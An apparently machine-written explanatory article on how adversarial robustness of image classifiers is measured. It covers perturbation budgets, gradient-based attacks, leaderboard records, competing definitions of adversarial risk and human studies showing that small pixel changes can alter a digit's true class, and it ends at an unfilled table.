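# The correct class in adversarial robustness tests, and the differences between human and machine perception

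## How image classifiers are tested with altered images

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial robustness test measures how often the classifier's answers stay correct under small, deliberate changes to the image. The tester starts with images that people have labelled and searches for a slight alteration of each one that makes the classifier give a wrong class. The tester then reports the share of images for which the search fails.

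The ground truth is the class that an evaluation counts as correct. For an altered image, evaluators nearly always reuse the label that people gave the original. How safe this is depends on what the labels record and how far the test allows an image to change.

### Classifiers, datasets and labels

Almost all the classifiers in this field are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called parameters, are set by training on labelled images. A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels becomes 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The network then outputs one probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is its answer. The networks that Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) examined in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*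 output 1,000 probabilities for each image. The probabilities always sum to one over the listed classes, so a standard classifier cannot output "none of these".

Training also needs a loss, which is a measure of how bad an output is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise it.

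Most of the evidence comes from a few public datasets. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Yann LeCun and colleagues assembled it in the 1990s from forms that high-school students and US Census Bureau employees had filled in for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. These people were copying printed digits, so an MNIST label largely records what the writer meant to write.

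CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Alex Krizhevsky described how the dataset was made in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (2009). The photographs came from web searches, and each was provisionally labelled with its search term. Paid students looked through the images found under each class name and removed those that did not fit. Krizhevsky and his colleagues then checked the students' work.

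ImageNet's creators did something similar on a much larger scale. They took class names from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, collected candidate images from search engines, and had several workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform vote on whether each image contained the named object. The commonly used version, ImageNet-1K, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, some as narrow as "indigo bird" or "tailed frog".

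The people who labelled CIFAR-10 and ImageNet mostly confirmed or rejected the class used to search for each image, rather than choosing from the whole list of classes. They saw only the unaltered images.

### The panda and the gibbon

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported, in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a change too small for people to notice. The standard example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy. They took a photograph that a network classified as a panda with a probability of 57.7%, calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and shifted every value by the same tiny amount in the direction that would. The network then classified the photograph as a gibbon with a probability of 99.3%.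 The added pattern looks like coloured static when amplified, but is invisible at the strength they used.

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier err. The second panda photograph clearly fits this definition, because nobody would dispute that it still shows a panda.

### Distances and budgets

A test needs a rule for what counts as a small change, and the rule is usually based on the distance between the pixel values of the two images. If x is the original image and x′ is the altered one, their difference is δ = x′ − x, which has one entry δᵢ for each pixel value.

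- The L0 distance is the number of entries δᵢ that are not zero. It counts how many values changed and ignores by how much.
- The L2 distance is √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary straight-line distance.
- The L-infinity distance, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest of the absolute values |δᵢ|. It ignores how many values changed.

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest distance allowed in the test. For CIFAR-10, the most common budget is an L-infinity distance of 8/255. Image files store colour as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1, so this budget allows each stored value to change by up to 8. A red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, a change of up to about 3% of the full range in either direction. A value of 3 may become anything from 0 to 11, since it cannot go below zero.

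Although the permitted change to each value is small, all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can change at once, each up or down independently of the others. Even if only whole numbers are counted, an image with no values near the ends of the scale has 17 options for each value. This gives 17 to the power of 3,072 permitted images, a number with 3,780 digits.

A budget in one distance has no exact equivalent in another. For CIFAR-10, the usual budgets are 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L-infinity. An attacker who uses the whole L2 budget on one pixel value can change that value by half its full range, which is far above the L-infinity limit. Spread evenly over the whole image, the same L2 budget changes each value by little more than 2/255, which is well below that limit. For ImageNet, the usual L-infinity budget is smaller, at 4/255.

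None of these distances measures changes in what the image shows. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel keeps the scene the same but can exceed every budget mentioned here.

### Searching for the worst alteration

Nobody can try all the permitted images, so testers search. Projected gradient descent, the standard method, starts from a random change within the budget and computes the gradient of the loss: for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that value moved. It then moves every value one small step in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back whatever has left the budget, and repeats. In symbols, with f for the classifier, y for the label, L for the loss, α for the step size and Π for the cutting back, each round replaces δ with

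Π( δ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δ), y)) ).

The panda took a single step of this kind.

The same search also supplies the main defence. In adversarial training, developers attack each training image as training goes on and train the classifier on the result. They look for parameters θ that minimise the average, over labelled images (x, y), of the worst loss within the budget:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

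Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten attack steps of size 2/255 on every training image, and estimated that each training iteration took nine times the usual computation. Reznik and colleagues point out that the benefit is also narrow, because the training only makes a classifier's answers stable within a stated distance of natural images.

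An attack can fail because the classifier is robust or because the attack is weak, and early defences often seemed robust for the second reason. Some of them distorted the gradients, so attacks that followed gradients failed even though adversarial examples still existed within the budget. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein responded in 2020 with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the tester doesn't need to tune. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists them. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size and use different loss functions. The FAB attack looks for the smallest change that moves an image into another class. The Square attack uses no gradients. It alters square patches at random and keeps the changes that lower the classifier's score for the labelled class. A classifier gets credit for an image only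 if all four attacks fail. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the current standard tool.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. A stronger attack might cause more errors, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. Even good attacks can give different results. Bartoldson and colleagues note that 40 steps of projected gradient descent give accuracies about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does.

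A robustness certificate is a proof that, for one classifier and one image, no change within the budget alters the answer. In one well-known method, randomised smoothing, the classifier labels many noisy copies of the image, and the most common label becomes the answer. The size of the majority determines an L2 distance within which that answer cannot change, up to a small chance of error from the sampling. The share of images that have a certificate and are given their labelled class is a lower limit on robustness, usually well below the estimate from attacks. A certificate proves only that the answer stays constant, so the label is still needed to judge whether the answer is correct.

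### The leaderboard and the current records

Most published results are compared with those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues started in 2020. According to its documentation, RobustBench focuses on robustness measured by attacks but also accepts classifiers with certificates. It scores every entry with AutoAttack. To keep developers from tailoring defences to that one set of attacks, it also includes results from adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence.

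In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained classifiers on the leaderboard in July 2026 with ordinary ones. The table gives the top entry for each test, its accuracy on unaltered images, and the best accuracy of any ordinary classifier in his comparison on the same dataset. CIFAR-100 is a companion dataset to CIFAR-10 and has 100 classes.

| Test | Best robust accuracy | Same classifier, unaltered images | Best ordinary classifier, unaltered images |
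|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

All four records date from June 2024 and come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). The method freezes the parameters of an adversarially trained classifier and inserts a filter before each activation function (the non-linear steps between a network's layers). The filter replaces any internal value close to its average over the training set with that average, so that an attacker can no longer exploit small changes there. This raised the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28%. Because the filter passes on no gradient for the values it replaces, it is the kind of defence for which adaptive attacks matter most.

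The CIFAR-10 figure has barely changed since. Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 74% earlier in 2024 with 300 million synthetic training images, and Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% with a different type of network in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). The leaderboard seems to have stopped receiving entries, since Bunzel found none from after 2024. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the classifier from Bartoldson's group first on CIFAR-10, probably from an older copy of the ranking.

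Researchers have achieved better results on ImageNet than the leaderboard shows. In 2024, Wang and colleagues reported 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget of 4/255, nearly nine points above the top entry in Bunzel's catalogue. Their network has a billion parameters, and they trained it on more than a billion captioned images from the web. They tested it on 5,000 images, following the leaderboard's practice. With a sample of that size, chance can shift a result by about a point, which is too little to explain the gap.

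These accuracies are low compared with the last column of the table, but ordinary classifiers do far worse under attack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack pushed nearly all classifiers without robust training below 10% accuracy. However, robust training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Where Bunzel could compare classifiers with the same architecture, the adversarially trained ones were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at the L-infinity budget and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

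### Whose label is it?

All of these procedures use the same label, y, as the correct class. The attack raises the loss against y, adversarial training lowers it, and the leaderboard counts how often the classifier's answer equals y. A student or an online worker gave that label to the original image x, and usually nobody has labeled the altered image x + δ.

Testers rely on the label-preservation assumption, that every change within the budget leaves the correct class unchanged. This is plainly true for the panda. For a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels in which every value may move by 8 steps, it depends on what people would see in the altered image, and Bartoldson and colleagues show CIFAR-10 images altered by AutoAttack for which the assumption fails. The score records an error whenever the classifier's answer to an altered image differs from the original's label, though that answer may be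 correct if the alteration changed the class.

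## Three definitions of an error on an altered image

Researchers use three definitions of an error on an altered image, often without stating which one they mean. One compares the classifier's answer with the label of the original image, and the other two compare it with something else. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions by what each one compares the answer with.

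Let h(x) be the class that the classifier gives to an image x, and let c(x) be the correct class, so that the label y is c(x). Let x′ be any image within the budget ε of x. The attacker succeeds on x if some x′ meets the chosen condition:

- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The alteration changes the classifier's answer.
- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer to the altered image differs from the correct class of the original.
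- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer to the altered image differs from the correct class of the altered image itself.

The term "corrupted instance" reflects the classifier's goal of recovering the original's class from a damaged copy. The "error region" is the set of all inputs on which h and c disagree, and the attacker tries to push x into it. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the corrupted-instance definition "constant in the ball" and the error-region definition "exact in the ball", where the ball is the set of inputs within the budget.

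Each definition has its own adversarial risk, which is the probability that the attacker succeeds on a randomly drawn x. For the error region, for example, it is

Pr over x of [ there is an x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and h(x′) ≠ c(x′) ].

When the budget is zero, x′ equals x. The corrupted-instance and error-region risks then both equal the ordinary error rate, and the prediction-change risk is zero.

### A worked example

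Suppose each input is a single number x, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The correct class is A below 0.5 and B from 0.5 upwards. The classifier switches from A to B at 0.6, so it is wrong on every input between 0.5 and 0.6, and its ordinary error rate is 0.10. The attacker may move x up or down by at most 0.05.

Under the prediction-change definition, the attacker has to move x across 0.6, where the classifier's output changes. The attacker can do this for every x between 0.55 and 0.65, so the risk is 0.10.

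Under the corrupted-instance definition, the attacker succeeds if the classifier's answer differs from the correct class of the original x. If x is below 0.5, its class is A, and the attacker would have to reach 0.6 to get the answer B, which is too far. If x is 0.5 or more, its class is B, and the attacker needs to reach a value below 0.6, which is possible for every x between 0.5 and 0.65. The risk is therefore 0.15, of which 0.10 comes from inputs that the classifier got wrong before any attack.

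Under the error-region definition, the attacker succeeds by reaching any value between 0.5 and 0.6, where the classifier and the truth disagree. Every x between 0.45 and 0.65 is close enough, so the risk is 0.20. The additional 0.05 comes from inputs between 0.45 and 0.5. If the attacker moves x from 0.48 to 0.52, the correct class changes from A to B, but the classifier still answers A. A corrupted-instance test counts that answer as correct because the original x belonged to class A.

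The same calculation for other classifiers gives the following risks.

| Classifier | Ordinary error rate | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches at 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Switches at 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Switches at 0.5, like the truth | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Always answers A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

A classifier that always gives the true class has an error-region risk of zero, because it has no error region for an attacker to reach. However, its prediction-change and corrupted-instance risks are both 0.10. An attacker can move an input from 0.48 to 0.52, where the classifier correctly changes its answer, but both definitions count the change as an error.

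The corrupted-instance risk also does not distinguish the perfect classifier from the one that switches at 0.55, which gets 5% of unaltered inputs wrong. The risk is 0.10 for every switching point from 0.45 to 0.55. Under prediction change, a classifier that ignores its input has zero risk, as the last row shows. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) avoids relying on prediction change because a network can satisfy it by always giving the same wrong answer.

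A perfect classifier can have the highest possible corrupted-instance risk. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which take a string of bits and return whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping any one of the bits in those positions changes the correct answer. If the adversary can flip one bit, the true rule therefore has a corrupted-instance risk of 1 and an error-region risk of 0.

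### The definition that benchmarks use

Benchmarks compare every answer with y, the label of the original image, so they compute the corrupted-instance risk. Robust accuracy measured by attacks is therefore an upper estimate of one minus that risk.

A robustness certificate alone rules out only prediction change. If testers also require the prediction to match the original image's label, the result is also a score under the corrupted-instance definition.

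Diochnos and colleagues argue that the error region should be the default definition because it is the only one of the three that guarantees that the classifier is wrong about the altered image. But measuring risk under this definition requires c(x′), the correct class of the altered image, and Wang, Webb and Rainforth point out that testers usually cannot do this because they lack labels for altered inputs.

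Collecting more human labels solves only part of the problem. If a panel labels every altered image that an ordinary attack finds, the tester can remove the false alarms, where the alteration changed the correct class and the classifier's answer changed to match. The panel won't see the opposite case, where the correct class changed but the classifier's answer didn't, because an ordinary attack discards every image on which the answer still equals the old label. To find those images, the tester would need the correct class of each candidate during the search.

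Gourdeau and colleagues study this problem using membership queries, in which the learner requests the correct class of any input it chooses. They note that if the number of possible inputs is finite, a learner with unlimited queries can compute the error-region risk exactly. The number of digital images is finite, but no panel could label all permitted alterations of even one CIFAR-10 photograph. A tester could only label a sample or rely on assumptions about how c behaves between labelled images.

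### When the three definitions agree

The definitions are equivalent if the classifier is right on the unaltered images, so that h(x) = c(x), and the true class stays the same within the perturbation budget, so that c(x′) = c(x). Diochnos and colleagues call these conditions "initial correctness" and "truth proximity". Truth proximity is another name for the label-preservation assumption.

If no alteration within the budget changes the correct class, then c(x′) = c(x), so the corrupted-instance and error-region risks are equal for every classifier, however inaccurate. If the classifier is right on the unaltered images, then h(x) = c(x), so the prediction-change and corrupted-instance risks are equal.

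In the worked example, removing all inputs between 0.45 and 0.55 would satisfy both conditions for the perfect classifier. No remaining input could then cross 0.5, so all three of the classifier's risks would be zero. The gap has to be 0.10 wide, twice the budget, because the attacker can push inputs toward the boundary from either side. More generally, Pydi and Jog (2022) state in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that, with two classes, a corrupted-instance risk of zero is possible only if the inputs of the two classes are at least 2ε apart.

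The definitions can disagree even when there is a gap in the data, because the correct class can change where there are no data. Suppose that all class A inputs are at exactly 0.3, that the correct class changes to B at 0.32, and that the classifier switches to B at 0.4. An attacker with a budget of 0.05 can move these inputs anywhere from 0.25 to 0.35. The classifier answers A throughout that range, so its corrupted-instance risk on these inputs is zero. Its error-region risk on them is 1, because the attacker can always move them to 0.33, where the correct class is B. Gourdeau and colleagues use a similar case to show that neither risk bounds the other.

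Diochnos and colleagues suggest that the definitions coincide for images that look alike to people, as does *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018). If so, the benchmarks' choice of definition makes no difference for images altered as slightly as the panda. But this has to be tested for each dataset and perturbation budget, and researchers have found images for which the definitions differ.

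### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

As Bunzel's comparison showed, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images somewhat. In *Robustness may be at odds with accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that robustness and accuracy are inherently in tension, so better training would not remove the conflict. Diochnos and colleagues note that this result uses the corrupted-instance definition. Under that definition, the scoring rule alone can create a conflict.

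Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, prove that the most accurate classifier and the one with the lowest corrupted-instance risk can disagree on half the data. Suppose that only two inputs ever occur, equally often, and that they are closer together than the budget. One always belongs to class A and the other always to class B. A classifier that labels both correctly has an ordinary error rate of 0 but a corrupted-instance risk of 1, because an attacker can change each input into the other, which the classifier labels differently. A classifier that always answers A is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, and its risk of 1/2 is the lowest any classifier can achieve.

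They also prove that the conflict disappears, with the lowest possible corrupted-instance risk equal to the lowest possible ordinary error rate, if and only if some maximally accurate classifier has a margin. This means that its answer is constant within the budget around practically every input that occurs. They construct data with a clean gap between the classes for which exceeding the right budget even slightly makes the two optimal classifiers disagree on half the inputs.

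Pydi and Jog use only definitions from the corrupted-instance family. They prove when researchers' different mathematical descriptions of the attacker, such as moving single inputs or shifting the whole distribution of each class, give the same risk. They also show that the lowest achievable risk equals the error rate of the best classifier on the hardest pair of shifted distributions. In the worked example, the attacker can move every class A input between 0.4 and 0.5 up by 0.05, and every class B input between 0.5 and 0.6 down by 0.05. Both groups then cover the range from 0.45 to 0.55, and no classifier can tell them apart, so any classifier must get at least half of them wrong, which is 10% of all inputs. The perfect classifier's risk of 0.10 is therefore the lowest that any training method could achieve.

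Pydi and Jog add that the risk under prediction change can be zero even without a gap between the classes. This is true only because a constant classifier always has zero risk under this definition. As the worked example showed, a perfect classifier can still do badly under prediction change.

With a larger budget, the corrupted-instance definition can give a useless classifier a lower risk than a perfect one. If the budget in the example rises to 0.3, the perfect classifier's risk is 0.60, while the classifier that always answers A stays at 0.50. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which the budget covers the whole input space. A constant classifier then has the lowest corrupted-instance risk, while the ground-truth function still has the lowest error-region risk.

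Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, tried to remove the conflict by changing what counts as an attack. They introduce a reference classifier g, which for images would be human vision. An alteration is adversarial only if the classifier and g give the original image the same class, g also gives the altered image that class, and the classifier does not. Errors on unaltered images count separately as ordinary errors. In the worked example, with the truth as g, this definition gives an adversarial risk of 0.05 for the classifier that switches at 0.6 and 0 for the perfect one.

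They then consider training that minimises

(ordinary error rate) + λ · (adversarial risk),

where λ sets how much robustness matters. If g is as accurate as any classifier can be, then for every λ ≥ 0 the minimum lies at a classifier that is also maximally accurate, so nothing has to be traded away. If they drop the requirement that g keep its class, they need a margin to get the same result. Without a margin, and with λ large enough, the minimum lies at a classifier that is less accurate than it could be.

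Suggala and colleagues illustrated this with 100,000 artificial data points spread over two squares two units apart. Points in the right square have the label 1 with probability 0.7, and points in the left square with probability 0.3, so even the best classifier is wrong 30% of the time. They trained linear classifiers under the usual definition. The ordinary error rate stayed at 30% for budgets up to 1, half the gap between the squares, but could rise above that for larger budgets.

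These theorems don't imply that every accurate classifier is robust. Suggala and colleagues also construct classifiers with an ordinary error rate within 0.02 of the best possible but an adversarial risk of at least 0.95, even under their own definition. The classifiers give tiny weights to many irrelevant features, and an attacker can push all of those features in the same direction at once. The result that there is no trade-off between accuracy and robustness also concerns the best of all possible classifiers, whereas a real network has limited capacity and a finite training set.

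Another important condition is that g be maximally accurate. If a different classifier predicts the labels better than g, the ordinary error rate pulls training towards that classifier while the adversarial term pulls it towards g, and the trade-off returns. Suggala and colleagues think the condition is reasonable for images because people usually supply both the labels and the standard of robustness. It would fail if an image contained patterns that predicted its label but were invisible to people.

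Chowdhury and Urner keep the corrupted-instance comparison but let the budget vary from input to input. They propose that a classifier's answer should stay constant around an input only as far as the most accurate classifier's answer does. That classifier is unknown for real data, so they set the local budget around each training example to at most half the distance to the nearest example of another class. The regions around examples of different classes then never overlap. In *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022), the published version of this work, they prove that if each input has only one correct class, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on data expanded using these budgets still approaches perfect accuracy as the data grow. Such a classifier copies the label of the nearest training example, and is much simpler than the networks on the leaderboard.

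*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) develops a similar idea, replacing the single fixed radius with a separate region of robustness around each input. It defines an ideal classifier whose accuracy under attack within those regions equals the best possible ordinary accuracy. For neural networks, *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* makes a related suggestion that the output should change with the true class probabilities. It attributes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy to the requirement that the output stay the same throughout the budget.

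If the benchmark datasets have a margin at the budgets in use, an ideal classifier would lose no accuracy, so the observed loss must come from limited data, limited networks or imperfect training. If they don't, the definition of an error may cause some of the loss. Suggala and colleagues cite user studies suggesting that CIFAR-10 has no margin at an L-infinity budget of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255, but they leave the question open for the usual budgets.

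### Limits on robustness under the error-region definition

Under the error-region definition, a perfect classifier has no errors, but switching to this definition can make an imperfect classifier look worse. Diochnos and colleagues show this with monotone conjunctions, which are rules that output "yes" only if every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the true rule's list has five bits, and the classifier's list has those five and 95 others. On random strings, the classifier is wrong only about 3% of the time, since both rules nearly always output "no".

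To change the classifier's answer from "no" to "yes", an attacker has to turn all 100 listed bits into ones, which takes about 50 flips on average. The classifier therefore looks very robust under the prediction-change definition. But an attacker who only wants it to be wrong can turn the five bits of the true rule into ones. The correct answer is then "yes", while the classifier still answers "no" if at least one of the other 95 bits is 0. A sixth flip can set one of them to 0 if necessary, so at most six flips are enough for any string. Under the corrupted-instance definition, an attacker needs a budget of 100 flips to succeed on every string. The classifier looks robust under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions because its long list of unnecessary conditions makes its answer hard to change.

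Diochnos and colleagues also prove a limit for every imperfect classifier when the inputs are random strings of n bits. If the ordinary error rate is 1%, an attacker can raise the error-region risk to 50% by flipping about 1.17√n bits, and to 99% by flipping about 2.34√n. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is about 117 and 234 flips. This is possible because, in a space with so many dimensions, most points lie a short distance from any set that contains 1% of them, whatever its shape.

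Mahloujifar and colleagues extend this result to any space with concentration of measure, the property that most points lie close to any set containing at least half of them. They apply the property twice, first to show that an error region of constant size must lie close to at least half of all inputs, and then to show that this half must lie close to nearly all the rest. Both theorems require an error region, so they don't apply to a perfect classifier. Mahloujifar and colleagues also leave open whether natural images are concentrated in this sense, so the theorems don't apply directly to photographs.

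Gourdeau and colleagues use the same definition to ask whether a learner can find a robust classifier from labelled examples. Suppose the correct answer is either the first bit of a string or the second, and the two bits are equal in all the data. Then no number of examples can show which rule is the true one. Each rule has an ordinary error rate of zero, but an attacker can flip one of the two bits so that the rules give different answers. The classifier's answer is then wrong under one of the rules, so its error-region risk is at least 1/2 under at least one of them.

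They prove that for every nontrivial collection of possible rules, some distribution of data causes this trouble if the number of examples may grow only polynomially with the length of the string. This holds even when the attacker's budget is a single bit and the learner has unlimited computing power. Some distributions are easier. On random strings, for example, a learner can find robust monotone conjunctions as long as the budget grows no faster than the logarithm of n. The difficulty in the two-bit example also applies to images, because the training examples give the correct class only for inputs that occur naturally, while the definition also requires the right answer for inputs that occur only under attack.

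### Why Elsayed and colleagues use the original label

The theorems assume that every altered input has a correct class, but an experimenter has to decide what that class is. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) had to decide this carefully because they were testing whether altered images could mislead people who saw them only briefly. They used the corrupted-instance rule, which counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the label that people gave the unaltered image. They stated the assumption behind this rule, that their alterations were too small to change the true class.

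One could instead define an adversarial example as an image to which a classifier and a person give different answers. Elsayed and colleagues reject this because it would make adversarial examples for people impossible by definition. If c(x′) is the answer people give for x′, and h is also human judgment, then h and c are identical and the error-region risk is always zero. They compare this to judging whether a number is prime. People in a hurry are probably bad at this, and a model should give the correct answer rather than copy theirs.

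Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that object recognition has no standard of correctness as clear as the one for whether a number is prime. An altered photograph probably no longer shows a real scene, and they say it is philosophically difficult to define the real class of an image that does not show a real object. Using the unaltered photograph's label avoids this problem only if the alteration does not change the class.

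To make that plausible, they still relied on human judgment. In their main comparison, they let each stored colour value change by up to 32 out of 255, which is enough for people to notice. By their account, someone with unlimited time would still see the same class. The person with unlimited time supplies c, and the person who gets a brief glimpse takes the place of h.

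## Small changes that alter what people see

Researchers can test the label-preservation assumption by showing altered images to people. If people agree that an image altered within the budget now shows a different class, the assumption is false for that image.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, carried out this test on handwritten digits. They judge answers against an oracle, a function c that assigns the correct class to any input, or "none" if no class fits. In practice, the oracle is a panel of people. Starting from an image x that the classifier h gets right, they define two kinds of adversarial example x′ within the budget:

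- A sensitivity-based adversarial example changes the classifier's answer, so h(x′) ≠ h(x). Ordinary attacks search for these examples and assume that c(x′) = c(x).
- An invariance-based adversarial example changes the correct class to another class on the list, while the classifier's answer stays the same. Here c(x′) ≠ c(x), c(x′) is not "none", and h(x′) = h(x).

An invariance-based example is an error under the error-region definition but not under the corrupted-instance definition. The definition of an invariance-based example must include the budget, because without a limit on the size of the change, a tester could take any ordinary digit that the classifier misreads as an 8 and present it as an altered 8.

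The same researchers gave some simple examples a year earlier in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019). One is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or white, depending on whether its brightness is below or above 0.5. Most small changes do not push a pixel across 0.5, so this classifier is very robust in the usual sense. But an attacker can add strokes just below the threshold that turn a 1 into a 4 for a human reader, while the classifier receives the same black and white pixels as before.

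Another illustration uses points in 500 dimensions. Each point lies on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and its class is the sphere it lies on. The classifier measures a point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the 500 coordinates, but is still almost 100% accurate on ordinary test points. An attacker can move a point along the outer sphere so that more of its distance from the centre lies in the ignored coordinates. The measured distance shrinks and the classifier's answer changes to "inner", although the point is still on the outer sphere. An attacker can also move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates, and the classifier still answers "inner". Ignoring those coordinates causes both kinds of error, but a search for changed answers finds no errors around the inner sphere.

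### Why no budget avoids both kinds of error

A tester could try to rule out invariance-based examples by using a smaller budget. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that moves x into another class. If the budget is below ε*(x), no permitted change can move x into another class, though some might make the image unrecognisable.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that this leaves the classifier exposed to other errors, because pixel distances don't match what people see. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Otherwise there is distance-oracle misalignment. In their example, replacing the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple changes the image by an L2 distance of 19, the same as adding random noise too faint to notice.

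Suppose x₂ is the closest image to x that belongs to another class, and x₁ is further away but still belongs to the class of x. If developers train a classifier to be robust only up to ε*(x), it may misclassify x₁, which the training doesn't cover. A budget large enough to cover x₁ also covers x₂, so a classifier that is robust within that budget must incorrectly give x₂ the class of x. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no choice of budget prevents both kinds of error when the distance is misaligned.

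A better distance would solve the problem, but building an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. An aligned distance places every image closer to images of its own class than to any image of another class. Given such a distance, a nearest-neighbour classifier can store one example of each class and assign a new image the class of the closest example. It never makes a mistake, because the closest example always belongs to the correct class. Conversely, a perfect classifier can be used to build an aligned distance, by setting the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier puts them in the same class and 1 if it does not.

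Alignment requires two photographs of goldfinches in different poses and lighting to be closer together than a photograph of a goldfinch and the same photograph with a pineapple in the bird's place. A robustness test has a weaker requirement, that the class stay constant within the test's budget. The lemma therefore doesn't settle whether the small budgets in common use are safe. It does rule out an easy way to set a boundary around each image that includes all the harmless changes and excludes all the harmful ones.

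### Turning an 8 into a 3

To find out whether real test budgets include alterations that change the class, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits without using any classifier. For the L0 version, they took a test image, such as an 8, and compared it with all the training images of other digits. They could rotate the training images by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 of the 28 pixels, shear them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%, because these changes rarely alter which digit an image shows.

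If the nearest match was a 3, they marked the pixels where it differed from the 8 by more than half the brightness range and grouped these pixels into clusters. Each combination of clusters gave a candidate image, and a generative network scored how plausible each candidate was as a 3. This step discarded differences that did not help turn the 8 into a 3, and halved the number of changed pixels on average. The successful images differed from the originals in an average of 26 of 784 pixels.

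For the simpler L-infinity version, they chose a training image of another digit and moved every pixel of the test image towards it, as far as the budget allowed. They used budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, at least about ten times the usual budget for CIFAR-10. These budgets are large, since 0.5 would let an attacker turn every digit into the same plain grey square.

The researchers made 100 images with each automated attack. One researcher also edited 50 test images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the perturbation budget.

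Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on the same new digit. People had little trouble with the unaltered digits. They agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 images, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

The automated L0 attack succeeded on 55% of its images. The automated L-infinity attack succeeded on 21% at a budget of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4, while handmade images succeeded 26% and 88% of the time at the same budgets. The large difference at 0.4 shows that the automated attack missed many possible alterations, so its success rates are lower limits on the share of digits that can change class.

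Tramèr and colleagues then ran several classifiers on the altered digits that people had read as a new digit. The table compares three of these classifiers. Robust accuracy is accuracy on the original labels under an ordinary attack. Agreement is the share of these altered digits that the classifier labeled the same way people did.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy, 0.3 | Agreement with people, 0.3 | Robust accuracy, 0.4 | Agreement with people, 0.4 |
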